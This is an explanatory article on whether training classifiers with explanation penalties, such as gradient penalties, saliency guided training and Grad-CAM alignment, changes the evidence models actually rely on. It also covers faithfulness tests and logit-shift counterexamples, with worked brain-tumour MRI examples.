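# Do trained explanations show what a model relies on? Explanation penalties, restricted predictors and the tests that tell them apart

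## What a highlighted region claims about a model

An explanation map gives each part of an input a score that represents how much that part mattered to a model's prediction. The parts are pixels or small regions in an image, and words in a text. Software usually displays image scores as a heatmap over the picture. Researchers first used these maps to inspect classifiers after training. Many now also use them during training, adding a penalty that pushes the model towards maps that are sharper, steadier or closer to the evidence people consider relevant, in the hope that the model will come to use that evidence.

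When a classifier correctly names the type of tumour in a brain scan and its heatmap covers the tumour, the classifier may have relied on the tumour, its surroundings or both. A widely used public dataset holds single slices of MRI scans, each with one of three types of tumour. Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, reached high accuracy on this dataset with no information about the tumour. They attribute this to the way radiologists chose the slices, which left traces in the rest of the picture. For instance, a pituitary tumour sits at the base of the brain, so a slice that shows one also shows the anatomy at that level, and a model could name the tumour type from the anatomy.

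### Two ways to compute a map

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes. A grey-scale image enters it as a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. The network transforms these numbers layer by layer, using weights that training has set, and ends with one number per class. That number is the class's logit, written S(c) for class c. Logits can have any size and sign, so a last step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

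P(c) = exp S(c) / Σₖ exp S(k)

where the sum runs over all classes k. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for meningioma, glioma and pituitary tumour become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the glioma logit then drops to 0 and the others stay put, the probability of meningioma rises to 0.79, although nothing about the score for meningioma has changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with logits for this reason.

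Their map uses the gradient of the logit, and they motivate it with a linear model, in which the score of an image I is a weighted sum of its pixel values plus a constant:

S(I) = w·I + b

In a linear model, a pixel with weight 3 raises the score by 3 when it is brightened by one unit. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any particular image. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the score S with respect to each pixel of the image I, w = ∂S/∂I, together called the input gradient. The map shows the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel, or the largest absolute value among the channels for a colour image. One backward pass computes the whole map.

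The approximation holds only near the image, so an input gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while someone reading a heatmap usually wants to know the effect of a large one. Suppose a score rises with the brightness x of a pixel but levels off at 1, so that S = min(x, 1). At x = 3 the gradient is zero and the map leaves the pixel dark, yet blacking the pixel out would lower the score from 1 to 0.

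Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works at a coarser level. It applies to convolutional networks, whose layers scan an image for learned patterns. Each pattern yields a feature map, a small grid A(k) that records how strongly pattern k appears at each place. Selvaraju and colleagues take the last convolutional layer, on the reasoning that its patterns correspond to meaningful things such as parts of objects and that it still preserves where they are. They compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map, and average it over the Z cells of each map to get one weight per pattern:

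w(k) = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂A(k, i, j)

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

H(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ w(k) · A(k, i, j))

Suppose there are two patterns, with weights 0.5 and −0.2. At a cell over the tumour, their strengths are 4 and 1, so the cell's value is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. At a cell over the skull, their strengths are 0 and 5, so its value is −1, which the map shows as zero. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values to zero because these probably belong to other classes. They found that without this step the maps sometimes spread beyond the class in question. In the networks they used, the last layer's grid had 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a sizeable block of the image.

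These are two of many methods. Different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same model on the same input, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) note in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations. The look of the heatmaps is not enough to choose between them.

### Properties of maps and properties of models

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input matter more than others to the model's decision. That claim can be clear, steady and convincing but still false. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) observe in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that the same property may be called robustness in one paper and stability or even fidelity in another, so the terms need defining.

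*Sharpness* is how far a map concentrates its scores on few parts of the input. Reviews usually classify it as compactness or parsimony, since a short explanation takes less effort to read. *Consistency under transformation* is whether the map changes in the same way as the image. If the scan is flipped left to right, the new map should be the old one flipped. One can measure both properties without knowing where the tumour is or what the model does with it.

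Jacovi and Goldberg define *plausibility* as how convincing an explanation is to humans. With images, researchers often measure it as localisation, by comparing the map with a rationale, which is a region that a person has outlined as the reason for the label. They may compute the share of the total score that lies inside the outline, or check whether the highest-scoring pixel falls there.

A model *relies* on a part of the input if its output changes when the content of that part changes. A map's *faithfulness*, which some authors call fidelity, is the degree to which its ranking of the parts matches the model's reliance on them. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness more broadly, as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's "true reasoning process", and they want it measured on a graded scale because any summary of a large network loses something. The advantage of the narrower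 definition is that one can test how well a map meets it by changing parts of the input and recording the output.

Selvaraju and colleagues made an early test of this kind. They covered patches of an image, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the changes with the heatmap. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.220 for the best earlier method they tried, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Even Grad-CAM therefore left much of the model's behaviour unexplained.

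Human judges cannot replace such tests. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone able to see that a map is faithful would already understand the model and not need the map. Checking whether people work better with the explanations does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

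Any two of these properties can come apart. Four imaginary brain scan classifiers, each with its map, are enough to separate every pair.

| Model and map | Sharp | Consistent | Plausible | Faithful | Model relies on the tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses the anatomy around the skull base. The map is a small spot on the tumour and follows it when the scan is flipped. | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
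| The model uses a small marker printed on the scan. The map is a spot on the marker and follows it. | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| The model uses a tumour in the left half of the picture, but a spot on the skull if a flip moves the tumour to the right. The map changes accordingly. | yes | no | yes | yes | yes, before the flip |
| The model uses the tumour and much of the healthy tissue around it. The map is a wide glow over both and follows them. | no | yes | no | yes | yes |

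A map that doesn't flip when the image is flipped can still be accurate, if the model itself treats the two images differently. The wide glow accurately shows what its model relies on, but it would score worse than the misleading spot on the tumour on any test of sharpness or localisation.

### A faithful map of the wrong evidence

A faithful map can be useful because it shows that a model relies on the wrong evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It did well on further pictures from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test set, and the Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The search results were skewed: 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The model had learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but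 is not the evidence the task is about. When Selvaraju and colleagues added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of pictures per class the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%. This repair indirectly supports the maps, since it targeted the feature they had exposed.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, deliberately built the same situation. Their pictures show an item of clothing on a photographic background, and in one version a coloured square in the upper-left corner goes with the correct class in up to 95% of the training pictures. Ordinary training produced networks that classified better from the square alone than from the clothing alone. For such a network, a map that highlights the square can score very well on a test that deletes the highest-ranked pixels and measures how the prediction changes. Dembinsky and colleagues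 conclude that a high score on this test shows only that the map captures the model's current behaviour.

Inspecting a heatmap by eye also cannot show whether the map is true of the model or whether the model uses the evidence people meant it to use. If the heatmap highlights the background, either the model used the background or it used the object and the map is wrong. If the heatmap highlights the object, the model may have used the object, or it may have relied on something else that the map fails to show. The 2025 review by Dembinsky and colleagues points out that a viewer cannot tell these cases apart from the picture.

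### Adding the map to the training loss

Training adjusts a network's weights so as to lower a number, the loss. For a classifier this is usually the cross-entropy, −log P(y), where y is the correct class. It is near zero when the model gives the right answer a probability close to one, and for the probability of 0.67 above it is about 0.41. An explanation penalty is a second term that depends on the map:

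L = L_class + λ · L_expl

The constant λ sets how much the map counts relative to the label. The survey *Going Beyond XAI* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes penalties that compare the map with a human rationale from penalties that encourage a general property, such as sparsity. A simple penalty of the first kind is the share of the map outside the outline. If 70% of the map's score falls outside the tumour and λ is 0.5, the penalty adds 0.35 to the loss. The second kind needs no outlines. For example, in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained brain tumour classifiers with a term that encourages Grad-CAM maps to move with the image under flips and crops.

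The map is computed from the network's weights by a differentiable formula, so training can lower the penalty by changing those weights. The network may stop depending on the pixels outside the outline. Or its score may become flat around the training images, as min(x, 1) is flat at x = 3, so that the gradient there vanishes but a larger change to the same pixels still alters the prediction. The penalty is equally small in both cases.

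*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a different design for text, in which a selector picks some words and a predictor classifies from those words alone. The predictor never receives the unselected words, whatever its weights are, whereas a penalty is meant to influence how a predictor uses an input that it still receives in full.

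Supporters of explanation penalties expect a model trained to produce better maps to use better evidence too, at least when the rationale is right. If slice position predicts the label as well as the tumour does, labels alone cannot teach a network to prefer the tumour, but an outline of the tumour supplies the missing information. Gao and colleagues report encouraging results from most of the studies they surveyed, both for the explanations and for accuracy on new data.

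Sceptics answer that the map is only a proxy for the model's use of evidence. Dembinsky and colleagues appeal to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise for it. Akter and colleagues argue that a gain in localisation should be counted only as a gain in localisation.

Others prefer to control the input rather than the map, so the predictor sees only what the selector passes on. The weakness of this approach is that the selector still reads everything. It might highlight the beginning of a review when the verdict is positive and the end when it is negative. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that a predictor could then recover the answer from the position of the highlight, without using the words in it.

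## The case for training the explanation

A label specifies the right answer but not the evidence for it, so a network can use any evidence that predicts the label. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) illustrates the danger with a model for prioritising the care of pneumonia patients. The model had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to return to hospital. This was true in the data, because hospitals had given these patients better care from the start, but a hospital that acted on it would have put them at risk. A doctor could easily spot the mistake, but ordinary training gives the doctor no way to pass that knowledge on to the model.

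Ross and colleagues argue that if an explanation faithfully describes how a model behaves, then constraining the explanation to agree with expert knowledge should also bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge. Their method requires only that the model be differentiable, as almost every neural network is, and they tried it on images, text and tables.

### Penalising gradients outside the evidence

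The annotations form a table A, in which A(n, d) is 1 if feature d should be irrelevant to example n, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

L = −Σₙ log Pₙ(yₙ) + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d [A(n, d) · ∂/∂x(n, d) Σₖ log Pₙ(k)]² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, and the last is a standard penalty that keeps the network's weights θ small. The middle term adds up the log probabilities of all classes, differentiates the sum with respect to each feature, and squares the derivatives for the features that A marks as irrelevant. In most experiments λ₁ was 1,000. A marked pixel with a derivative of 0.02 therefore adds 1,000 × 0.0004 = 0.4 to the loss, about as much as the cross-entropy of an example whose correct class has a probability of 0.67.

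The penalty shrinks gradients outside the relevant region but doesn't constrain them inside it. Ross and colleagues chose this because a network can have small gradients on the right evidence when an input is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be. They preferred a penalty to deleting the features marked irrelevant because human annotations may be imprecise, and the network could not use a feature deleted by mistake. Using gradients also avoids having to decide what to replace irrelevant features with.

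Researchers usually choose a weight such as λ₁ by accuracy on a validation set, but a validation set from the same source as the training data contains the same shortcut and may favour the model that exploits it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the classification and explanation terms are about equal in size. In their experiments, missing this target by a factor of ten made little difference.

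Their best-known test uses MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. In a version called Decoy MNIST, every training image has a grey square in a randomly chosen corner, and the square's shade gives away the digit. In the test images the shade is random. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% on the test, compared with 96% for the same architecture on normal MNIST. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, the penalised network recovered the normal accuracy. A network that still relied on the squares would have kept making mistakes, so the result is evidence about the model as well as its explanation map.

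The method could also work with few annotations. For another test, Ross and colleagues made tiny coloured images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. Ordinary training always led to the corner rule. Penalising gradients in the corners switched the network to the top-row rule with around 1,000 annotated examples, or 5% of the dataset. Fifty annotated examples were enough if every training batch included some of them.

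If nobody can say which evidence is wrong, researchers can train a network, mark the features with its largest gradients as irrelevant, train a second network with a penalty on its gradients for those features, and repeat. This produces a series of classifiers that reach their answers in different ways, and an expert can choose among them. On Decoy MNIST, a single repetition restored normal accuracy.

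These were small networks with two hidden layers, and the shortcuts were in places that were easy to mark. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that input gradients are linear approximations of the model and can be zero far from a decision boundary. Much of the later work tries to base the penalty on more than the gradient at one point, or to do without the annotations.

### Masking the features with the smallest gradients

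Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, wanted cleaner gradient maps without any human input. In an ordinary network the gradients of irrelevant pixels are often far from zero and fluctuate, so that the map looks noisy. Their procedure repeats four steps for each batch of training examples:

1. Compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to every input feature, and rank the features by it.
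2. Make a copy of the input in which the k lowest-ranked features have new values. In images these are random values from the normal range. In text, a copy of the preceding high-ranked word takes the place of each low-ranked word.
3. Run the network on both the original x and the masked copy x̃.
4. Update the weights to lower the loss

L = −log P(y | x) + λ · D(P(· | x) ‖ P(· | x̃))

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

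D(P ‖ Q) = Σₖ P(k) log [P(k) / Q(k)]

The divergence is zero when the two predictions agree. Suppose a network gives the three tumour types probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 on the original scan, and 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 on the masked copy. With λ = 1, the value Ismail and colleagues used throughout, the divergence adds about 0.08 to the loss.

The map only determines which features to replace and does not appear in this loss. The network then has to give the same answer on an input that has actually changed, so the procedure directly trains what the network relies on. In the earlier example, the score min(x, 1) has zero gradient at x = 3, so any penalty on the gradient is also zero. Saliency guided training would rank the feature low and replace it, perhaps with 0.2. The score would drop from 1 to 0.2, and the divergence would push the network to stop depending on that feature.

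However, the procedure uses the network's own gradients to select what to mask. If the network relies on the grey square in Decoy MNIST, the square will rank high and stay unmasked. The procedure can therefore make a map more faithful to the model without steering the model towards the intended evidence. Ismail and colleagues present it as an alternative to methods that use correct explanations as a target, and their tests measure faithfulness.

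In the main image test, they removed the highest-ranked pixels from MNIST digits, filled the gaps with the black of the background, and measured the loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell more steeply after saliency guided training than after ordinary training, for all of the gradient-based methods used to rank the pixels. They restricted the test to MNIST because its background is known to carry no information. On other images, the fill itself may lower accuracy. A later section discusses this weakness of removal tests.

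For text, they measured how much the predicted probability fell when they deleted the highlighted words (comprehensiveness, where higher is better) and when they kept only those words (sufficiency, where lower is better). On film reviews, comprehensiveness for plain gradients rose from 0.200 to 0.240, compared with 0.056 for randomly chosen words, and sufficiency improved from 0.042 to 0.013. On a fact-checking dataset, comprehensiveness rose only from 0.007 to 0.008. On pairs of sentences, where the task is to say whether one follows from the other, sufficiency improved from 0.420 to 0.387, but keeping random words gave 0.366, so the highlighted words still preserved the prediction less well than random ones.

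The results on artificial time series also varied with the architecture. After guided training, maps from a convolutional network generally located the informative features more precisely, but for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, precision fell with five of the six explanation methods.

Ismail and colleagues report that the procedure preserved the networks' accuracy, so its main drawback is the extra computing time. Ordinary training on a set of small photographs took 118 passes through the data at about 24 seconds each, or 47 minutes. Guided training took 124 passes at 75 seconds each, or two hours and 35 minutes, and needed twice the memory.

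### Consistency as a training signal

Another way to avoid annotations is to compare maps with each other. Pillai, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, observe that when an image is shifted or zoomed, its heatmap often doesn't change in the same way. They train the network so that the Grad-CAM map of a transformed image matches the original image's map after the same transformation.

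Let g(x) be the Grad-CAM map of image x, and let T be a random combination of scaling, cropping and flipping. The two maps that should agree, the positive pair, are T(g(x)) and g(T(x)). In the first, the network processes the original image and the transformation is applied to its map. In the second, the network processes the transformed image. Both maps explain the class that the network ranked highest on the original. The negative pairs match T(g(x)) with the maps of the other images in the batch. For image i in a batch of n, the loss is

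Lᵢ = −log { exp[sim(Tᵢ(g(xᵢ)), g(Tᵢ(xᵢ))) / τ] / Σⱼ exp[sim(Tᵢ(g(xᵢ)), g(Tⱼ(xⱼ))) / τ] }

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which for these maps runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same pattern), and τ is a constant set to 0.5. The loss is low when a map resembles its positive partner more than it resembles the maps of other images. In a batch of 32, the loss would be log 32, or about 3.47, if all the maps were identical, and about 1.65 if each map matched its partner perfectly and had no overlap with the maps of other images. On ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, training with the extra term lowered the loss on new images from 3.15 to 2.64.

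The negative pairs are essential because without them a network can satisfy the consistency requirement by spreading its heatmap evenly over every image, and an even heatmap looks much the same after a flip. When Pillai and colleagues trained only on positive pairs, the share of the heatmap inside the object's bounding box fell to 40%, compared with 55% for an ordinary network. Adding negative pairs raised it to 72%.

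Those figures come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy there dropped from 76.1% to 74.6%, which Pillai and colleagues accepted. On tasks with closely similar classes, the penalty raised accuracy from 80.1% to 81.5% for bird species and from 83.7% to 85.7% for aircraft models. With only five training pictures per bird species, accuracy rose from 51.7% to 55.2%. The penalty can also be applied to unlabelled pictures. Training with it took about 100 hours instead of 70.

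They also tested faithfulness by restoring pixels to a blank image in the order of the Grad-CAM ranking. The prediction score, averaged over the restoration, rose from 0.486 to 0.522. For a second explanation method, which was not used in training, the share of the map inside the bounding box rose from 74.8% to 75.5%. Pillai and colleagues count this as generalisation, but the gain is only 0.7 points, compared with 17 for Grad-CAM.

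The loss does not refer to the evidence that a person would consider relevant. A map that follows a printed marker on a brain scan satisfies the positive pairs, and it also satisfies the negative pairs if the marker is in a different place on each scan. The same is true of a map that follows the grey squares in Decoy MNIST. Consistency can still be useful, because a network is hard to explain if it uses one part of an object before the image is flipped and another part afterwards. Pillai and colleagues describe their result as a model tuned to be explainable by a given method, and they assume that Grad-CAM is truthful.

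*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) applies the idea to a method that builds the important region one selection at a time. Constraining the whole sequence of selections, instead of only the final region, left accuracy on clean images at about 82.2% and raised it on noisy images from 45.5% to 53.1%. Both versions use the penalty, so the result is stronger evidence for constraining the sequence than for the penalty itself.

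### Changing the input or constraining the map

Saliency guided training and the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues work differently, though they are often grouped together. Saliency guided training alters the input and trains the network on its output, while the gradient penalty leaves the input unchanged and trains the network on its saliency map. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, used both in one system and measured what each contributed.

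Their task was visual question answering, in which a model receives a picture and a question about it. The picture enters as a set of detected objects, each described by a list of numbers, and human annotations divide the objects into relevant ones, e, and irrelevant ones, u. To hide an object, Ying and colleagues replace all its numbers with −1. They then train for four properties:

- *Sufficiency*: the model should give the right answer from the relevant objects alone. The loss is −log P(y | x_e), where x_e is the input with everything else hidden.
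- *Uncertainty*: given only the irrelevant objects, it should consider all answers about equally likely. The loss is the KL divergence D(U ‖ P(· | x_u)), where U gives every answer the same probability.
- *Invariance*: irrelevant objects should make no difference. One version compares the answers with and without some of these objects, using D(P(· | x_e) ‖ P(· | x_e+)), where x_e+ restores a random selection of them. Another version adds up the absolute scores that the model's explanation map gives to the irrelevant objects.
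- *Alignment*: the map should resemble the human annotation. The measure is the cosine similarity between the two.

Sufficiency, uncertainty and the first version of invariance use changed inputs. Alignment and the second version of invariance constrain the map, and plain gradients worked better for producing it than several methods that need more computation. The table gives results on artificial scenes of simple objects. The test set has a different mix of question types from the training set, so a model that has learned to guess from the wording does badly. Plausibility is the rank correlation between the map and the human annotation, times 100.

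| Added to ordinary training | Acts on | Accuracy after the shift (%) | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 36.8 | 28.8 |
| Sufficiency | input | 40.9 | 16.3 |
| Uncertainty | input | 38.3 | 8.6 |
| Invariance, by comparing answers | input | 35.9 | 14.3 |
| Invariance, by penalising the map | map | 38.9 | 28.6 |
| Alignment | map | 41.6 | 37.2 |
| VisFIS: all four, with invariance by penalty | both | 43.8 | 22.7 |

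Constraining the map helped here. Alignment was the most useful single objective, and penalising the map for irrelevant objects worked better than comparing answers. But the best model had less plausible maps than the network with ordinary training, so a researcher choosing between the two by how closely their maps matched the annotations would have picked the worse model.

Ying and colleagues also repeated the training with random annotations, because earlier methods for this task had improved as much with random annotations as with human ones. With random annotations, VisFIS reached only 33.3%, below ordinary training, so its improvement depended on what people had marked. VisFIS also raised accuracy after the shift on two sets of natural photographs, from 31.8% to 34.9% and from 28.8% to 31.2%.

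Ying and colleagues next looked at four million individual predictions on the artificial scenes, measuring how plausible each map was and, by hiding objects, how faithful it was. Where maps were unfaithful, plausibility had practically no relation to whether the answer was right. Where they were faithful, the relation was strong. The model was right about 90% of the time when the map was also highly plausible, and about 12.5% of the time when it was highly implausible. The best case for explanation penalties rests on this result. If a map is faithful to the model, its agreement with human evidence is informative, and training for that agreement is reasonable. They caution that the relation need not be causal.

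However, they found that a model's scores for using the right evidence on familiar data (sufficiency, uncertainty and invariance) did not improve predictions of its accuracy after the shift based on ordinary test accuracy. Test accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy after the shift, and adding the three scores gave 0.852.

### Penalising the gradient over a whole neighbourhood

A penalty on an explanation map is weak if the map doesn't reliably show what the model relies on. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, make this point about the method of Ross and colleagues. In a deep network, a tiny change to the input can drastically alter the gradient, so a small gradient at a training image guarantees little about nearby images. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) describes a related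 weakness in models trained with explanations alone, which may remain open to deliberate attacks that exploit features outside the relevant region.

Ghitu and colleagues therefore penalise the largest gradient that occurs anywhere near the image:

L = −log P(y) + λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, over all changes ξ with ‖ξ‖ < ε

The mask m is 1 for irrelevant features and 0 for relevant ones, and ⊙ multiplies feature by feature, so only irrelevant features vary and have their gradients counted. In the example of the score min(x, 1) at x = 3, the gradient is again zero, but a neighbourhood of radius 2.5 reaches down to x = 0.5, where the gradient is 1, so the penalty is no longer zero. With a radius of 1.5, the penalty would still be zero because the neighbourhood reaches only to x = 1.5, where the gradient is zero.

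If the gradient with respect to the irrelevant features stays below δ throughout the neighbourhood, changing those features within a distance ε can move the output by no more than δ · ε. The bound on the map therefore also limits how much the model relies on those features. Ghitu and colleagues derive a slightly looser bound, δε(1 + ε/2). The guarantee depends on the mask correctly identifying the irrelevant features and holds only within the neighbourhood, but a penalty on the gradient at one point offers no guarantee.

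Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for a large network, so they offer three approximations. The first samples random changes and keeps the worst. The second searches step by step for a bad case, as an attacker would. The third uses interval arithmetic, carrying a lower and an upper limit through every layer, to calculate a range that must contain every gradient in the neighbourhood. The range is wider than necessary, so this method overestimates the maximum rather than underestimating it.

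The tests measure behaviour. Each dataset divides into groups, and a model that depends on a shortcut does badly in groups where the shortcut is missing or misleading. The table shows average accuracy over the groups, followed by accuracy in the worst group. The last column gives the approximation that did best on each dataset.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty at the image only | Gradient penalty over a neighbourhood |
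|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 63.9 / 22.4 | 92.2 / 85.4 | 97.0 / 94.7 (intervals) |
| Film reviews with an added shortcut | 50.0 / 0.1 | 71.4 / 64.7 | 86.8 / 83.0 (search) |
| Photographs of skin lesions | 82.0 / 51.7 | 72.5 / 63.0 | 87.3 / 78.2 (sampling) |
| Photographs of plants | 70.8 / 52.5 | 74.5 / 64.8 | 82.7 / 82.3 (intervals) |

On skin lesions, the older penalty improved worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy by almost ten points. Ghitu and colleagues attribute the drop to the network becoming insensitive to both relevant and irrelevant features. Their own method avoided this drop, but its results depended on the approximation used. The sampling version did best on skin lesions, but on plants its average accuracy was lower than that of ordinary training, and its worst-group accuracy varied enormously between runs.

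A test on ImageNet photographs with marked objects compared the network's sensitivity to changes in the object with its sensitivity to changes elsewhere. The score was 48.5 after ordinary training, 51.6 with the older penalty and 68.5 with the search version, which also kept the full 99.1% accuracy. Annotating about a fifth of the training examples was enough to counter the shortcut. Of all the explanation penalties, the search version has the most direct evidence that training changes what a model uses.

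### Better masks and direct scores

Outlines of objects used to be expensive, which limited every method that depends on them. Many image collections now include them, and segmentation software can draw them on request. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, take advantage of this with a simple penalty on Grad-CAM maps. Let α be the average value of the map inside the outline and β the average outside it. The loss is

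L = −log P(y) + λ(β − α)

When λ is 1, a map that averages 0.2 inside the relevant region and 0.3 outside it adds 0.1 to the loss, while a map that averages 0.8 inside and 0.1 outside subtracts 0.7. Unlike the penalty of Ross and colleagues, this one also pushes the map up on the relevant region. Hundal and colleagues argue that a penalty on the outside alone does not push a network to cover parts of the object that its map has missed.

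They trained six kinds of network on breast ultrasound scans, pets and flowers. On the pet photographs, the overlap between the map and the outline (their shared area divided by the total area they cover) rose from 11% to 67% for ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. The maps also did better on removal tests. When pixels were blacked out in ranked order, the area under the confidence curve was 13.6% smaller than after ordinary training, and when pixels were restored it was 6.4% larger. These tests used the same Grad-CAM maps that the penalty had shaped.

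CAMAL had higher average accuracy than ordinary training in 16 of the 18 combinations of network and dataset. On the ultrasound scans, ResNet-18 improved from 80.1% to 84.1%. Hundal and colleagues measured this by cross-validation, so the test pictures came from the same collections as the training pictures and could contain the same shortcuts. A second comparison makes the source of the gain less clear. Hundal and colleagues also trained networks with rough target regions taken from CLIP, a general-purpose model of images and captions. The resulting maps overlapped the true outlines by only 2% to 13%, against 34% to 81% for CAMAL, but each method was more accurate about half the time. They conclude that the benefit may lie more in the quality of the maps than in task performance. Training took up to 5% longer for ResNet-18 and roughly 30% to 73% longer for the other networks, but CAMAL required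 no extra computation after training.

*Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) connects the map more closely to the model's behaviour. The method divides an image into 50 regions and searches for a small set that preserves the prediction when shown alone and weakens it when hidden. If the top region lies outside the object's outline, training lowers its score. Further regions outside the outline incur a penalty only if they add to the score. Since the score consists of the network's outputs on partly hidden images, the penalty constrains the map through changed inputs.

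The gain also appeared under explanation methods not used in training. Chen and colleagues tested three networks with two such methods, and in five of the six cases the peak of the explanation map fell on the object more often than after ordinary fine-tuning. For the convolutional network ResNet-101, the rate under Grad-CAM rose from 37.9% to 48.9%. They stress that such agreement does not prove that the network relies on the object.

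They also tested whether the outlines would be just as useful without an explanation penalty. They trained two further sets of networks, using the same outlines only to remove the background from some training images or replace it with another. Across six comparisons, accuracy averaged 68.64% with the explanation penalty, 67.64% with background removal and 67.35% with background replacement. However, one of the simpler methods did best in three of the six. In an independent trial with planted shortcuts, Dembinsky and colleagues obtained larger gains from changing the training images than from constraining the maps.

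## The case that an explanation can change without the model's evidence changing

An explanation penalty rules out models with the wrong kind of explanation map, but many models remain, and they need not all use the same evidence. Sceptics base their case on this fact. If two models use the same evidence but have different maps, training can replace one with the other, improving the map without changing the evidence used. Sceptics must show that such pairs exist and that training is liable to produce the model with the better map but the same evidence.

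### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, give a recipe for such pairs. Take any classifier with logits S(k), choose any function g of the input x, and add g(x) to every logit. The new probability of class c is

exp[S(c) + g(x)] / Σₖ exp[S(k) + g(x)] = exp g(x) · exp S(c) / [exp g(x) · Σₖ exp S(k)] = P(c)

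The factor exp g(x) cancels, so the two classifiers give the same probabilities for every input, including inputs with parts deleted or replaced. They therefore rely on the same things. However, the gradient of the logit changes from ∂S(c)/∂x to ∂S(c)/∂x + ∂g/∂x, and g can be chosen freely.

Suppose a classifier has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two classes with logits 2·x1 and 0, so its prediction depends only on x1. We then add g = −2·x1 + 3·x2 to both logits.

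| | Original classifier | After adding g |
|---|---|---|
| First logit | 2·x1 | 3·x2 |
| Second logit | 0 | −2·x1 + 3·x2 |
| Gradient of the first logit with respect to x1 and x2 | 2 and 0 | 0 and 3 |
| Probability of the first class at x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| The same with x1 set to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same with x2 set to 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The new map highlights only x2. Suppose an expert has marked x2 as the right evidence and x1 as irrelevant, and training penalises the squared gradient of the first logit with respect to x1. The penalty is 4 for the original classifier and 0 for the new one. The new map matches the expert's marking, but x2 still has no effect on the prediction.

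A prediction depends only on the differences between logits, so a single logit, which Simonyan and colleagues preferred to a probability, cannot explain it.

### The same freedom in class activation maps

In many convolutional networks, such a shift requires only a change to the last layer. These networks average each feature map over the image and compute every logit as a weighted sum of the averages. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) points out that adding a constant to one feature map's weight in every class moves all logits by the same amount. The probabilities do not change, but the heatmap becomes brighter wherever that feature is strong.

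In the earlier Grad-CAM example, two patterns had weights of 0.5 and −0.2, and the map was 1.8 over the tumour and zero over the skull. If the second weight rises by 1 for every class, the tumour cell becomes 0.5 · 4 + 0.8 · 1 = 2.8 and the skull cell becomes 0.8 · 5 = 4. The brightest spot moves from the tumour to the skull, but the diagnosis stays the same for every scan.

Setpal and Liu (2026) prove a more general result in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* for HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM whose cells add up exactly to the logit in such networks. Adding any single grid of numbers M to every class's map leaves the probabilities unchanged. The theorem concerns the maps, and a particular network may not have weights that would produce every M.

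Their remedy is to subtract one class's map from another's, which cancels M. In the two-input example, the difference between the gradients of the two logits is 2 for x1 and 0 for x2, before and after the shift. A two-class model with a single logit doesn't have this problem, because its logit already represents the difference between the classes.

Setpal and Liu also show examples from a network trained with GALS, an earlier method that trains Grad-CAM maps towards a target region. In these examples, the ordinary map highlights the object, but the difference map highlights the background, and the network predicts the class that went with that background during training.

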